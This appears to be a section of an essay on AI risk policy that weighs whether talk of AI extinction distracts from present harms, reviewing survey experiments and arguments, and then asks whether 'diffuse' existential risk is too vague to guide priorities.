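Critics of the focus on extinction often say it distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow "when AI poses risks today". The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion tactic by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

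Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from articles and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the debate over policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
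- Politicians write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries too, usually by playing down dangers, as tobacco companies did. Companies also respond to present problems. Google, for example, took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

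The Newsom example is out of date, because he signed SB 53 the following year. His signing it shows that politicians do pass laws about possible catastrophes, but it doesn't show that they neglect present harms as a result. California also passed a law on companion chatbots that autumn.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. Removing bias from training data might be a high priority for someone concerned with discrimination but do little to prevent an AI takeover. They mainly answer that the amount of attention is not always fixed, and that worry about extinction can lead people to take other risks more seriously. That answer is plausible for public debate, which can grow, but less so for a legislative committee with ten days of hearings to divide among all its subjects. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme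 risks from AI, though his affiliation does not weaken the reasoning.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect of such narratives on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They assigned some participants to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

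Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, where the effect was unclear.

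One result did hint at distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, so about three or four would seem significant at the usual 5% level even if none of the effects were real. Corrected for this, the drop fell just short of significance. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

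Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants gave their ratings in the same survey and could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a research funder that pays for one project has less money for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Researchers could study this by comparing how agencies and funders divided staff and money before and after extinction became a prominent subject.

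The conflict would also shrink if the same work reduced both kinds of harm. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that present AI systems can make other existential risks worse, in addition to the harm they do now, which would make them risk factors in Ord's sense. They call their paper a first step and leave estimates of the likelihoods to later work. The argument gives people worried about extinction a reason to care about misinformation, but it could also lead them to neglect present harms that have no plausible connection to extinction.

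### Whether diffuse risk is too vague to guide policy

The opposite danger is counting everything as an existential risk. Loneliness, public debt and bad roads all weaken society a little. If each counts as a contribution to the end of civilization, officials can no longer use the concept of existential risk to decide what to do first.

Advice to reduce diffuse risk is empty if every social problem counts as a diffuse risk. Swoboda and colleagues describe a similar problem with some critics' argument that AI threatens humanity only through human failings, such as carelessness and greed, so people should work on those failings and worry less about superintelligence. If every harm from technology counts as a human failing, that advice is trivially true and doesn't tell anyone what to do.

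A simple calculation shows what officials would need to know to set priorities. Let R be the total existential risk from all causes and R₁ the part that comes from one decisive event. With the same money, a government could cut R₁ by a share s or cut every risk by a share g. The general measure is better when

g × R > s × R₁

Suppose that the targeted measure would halve the risk from engineered pandemics, and that the general one would cut all risks by 5%. The targeted measure is then better if such pandemics account for more than a tenth of total risk. By Ord's estimates they account for a fifth. Someone who expects most of the danger to come from slow decline might put their share at 2% and choose the general measure. The framing therefore matters a great deal here, but so does how much each measure reduces risk, and evidence about that could persuade people on both sides.

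One reply from defenders of the diffuse framing is that Kasirzadeh counts only "critically significant" harms, which would rule out many ordinary problems. She suggests setting the threshold using risk assessments, past trends and expert opinion, then updating it as conditions change. The procedure is sensible, but until someone carries it out, her definition leaves unclear which harms to include.

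Manheim replies that some risks are inherently hard to specify. Methods for estimating the risk from a known hazard do not suit a failure caused by an unknown combination of systems. Following Seth Baum, he thinks resilience is especially useful when people have underestimated a danger or cannot quantify it. He leaves open how fragility compares with other threats and recommends starting with cheap measures, such as finding and fixing shared weaknesses. These are easy to justify under uncertainty, but his argument is less helpful for deciding on expensive measures.

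Defenders can also point out that decisive risk is not very precise either. Extinction is a clear outcome, but estimates of its probability are personal judgments, and accounts of AI takeover often leave out how it would happen. This fairly answers anyone who would dismiss diffuse risk for lacking numbers, but it does not help an official choose between repairing courts and repairing power grids.

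The framing would be more useful if its supporters named the harm, the capacity it reduces, and the shock that would then do more damage. For example, they might claim that repeated cyberattacks have used up half of a region's hospital emergency funds, and that the next attack will therefore close wards for twice as long. Officials could check the accounts now and measure the closures after the next attack. Such a claim is harder to make about a hiring program that unfairly rejects women, but a government should still forbid the program because it wrongs those women.
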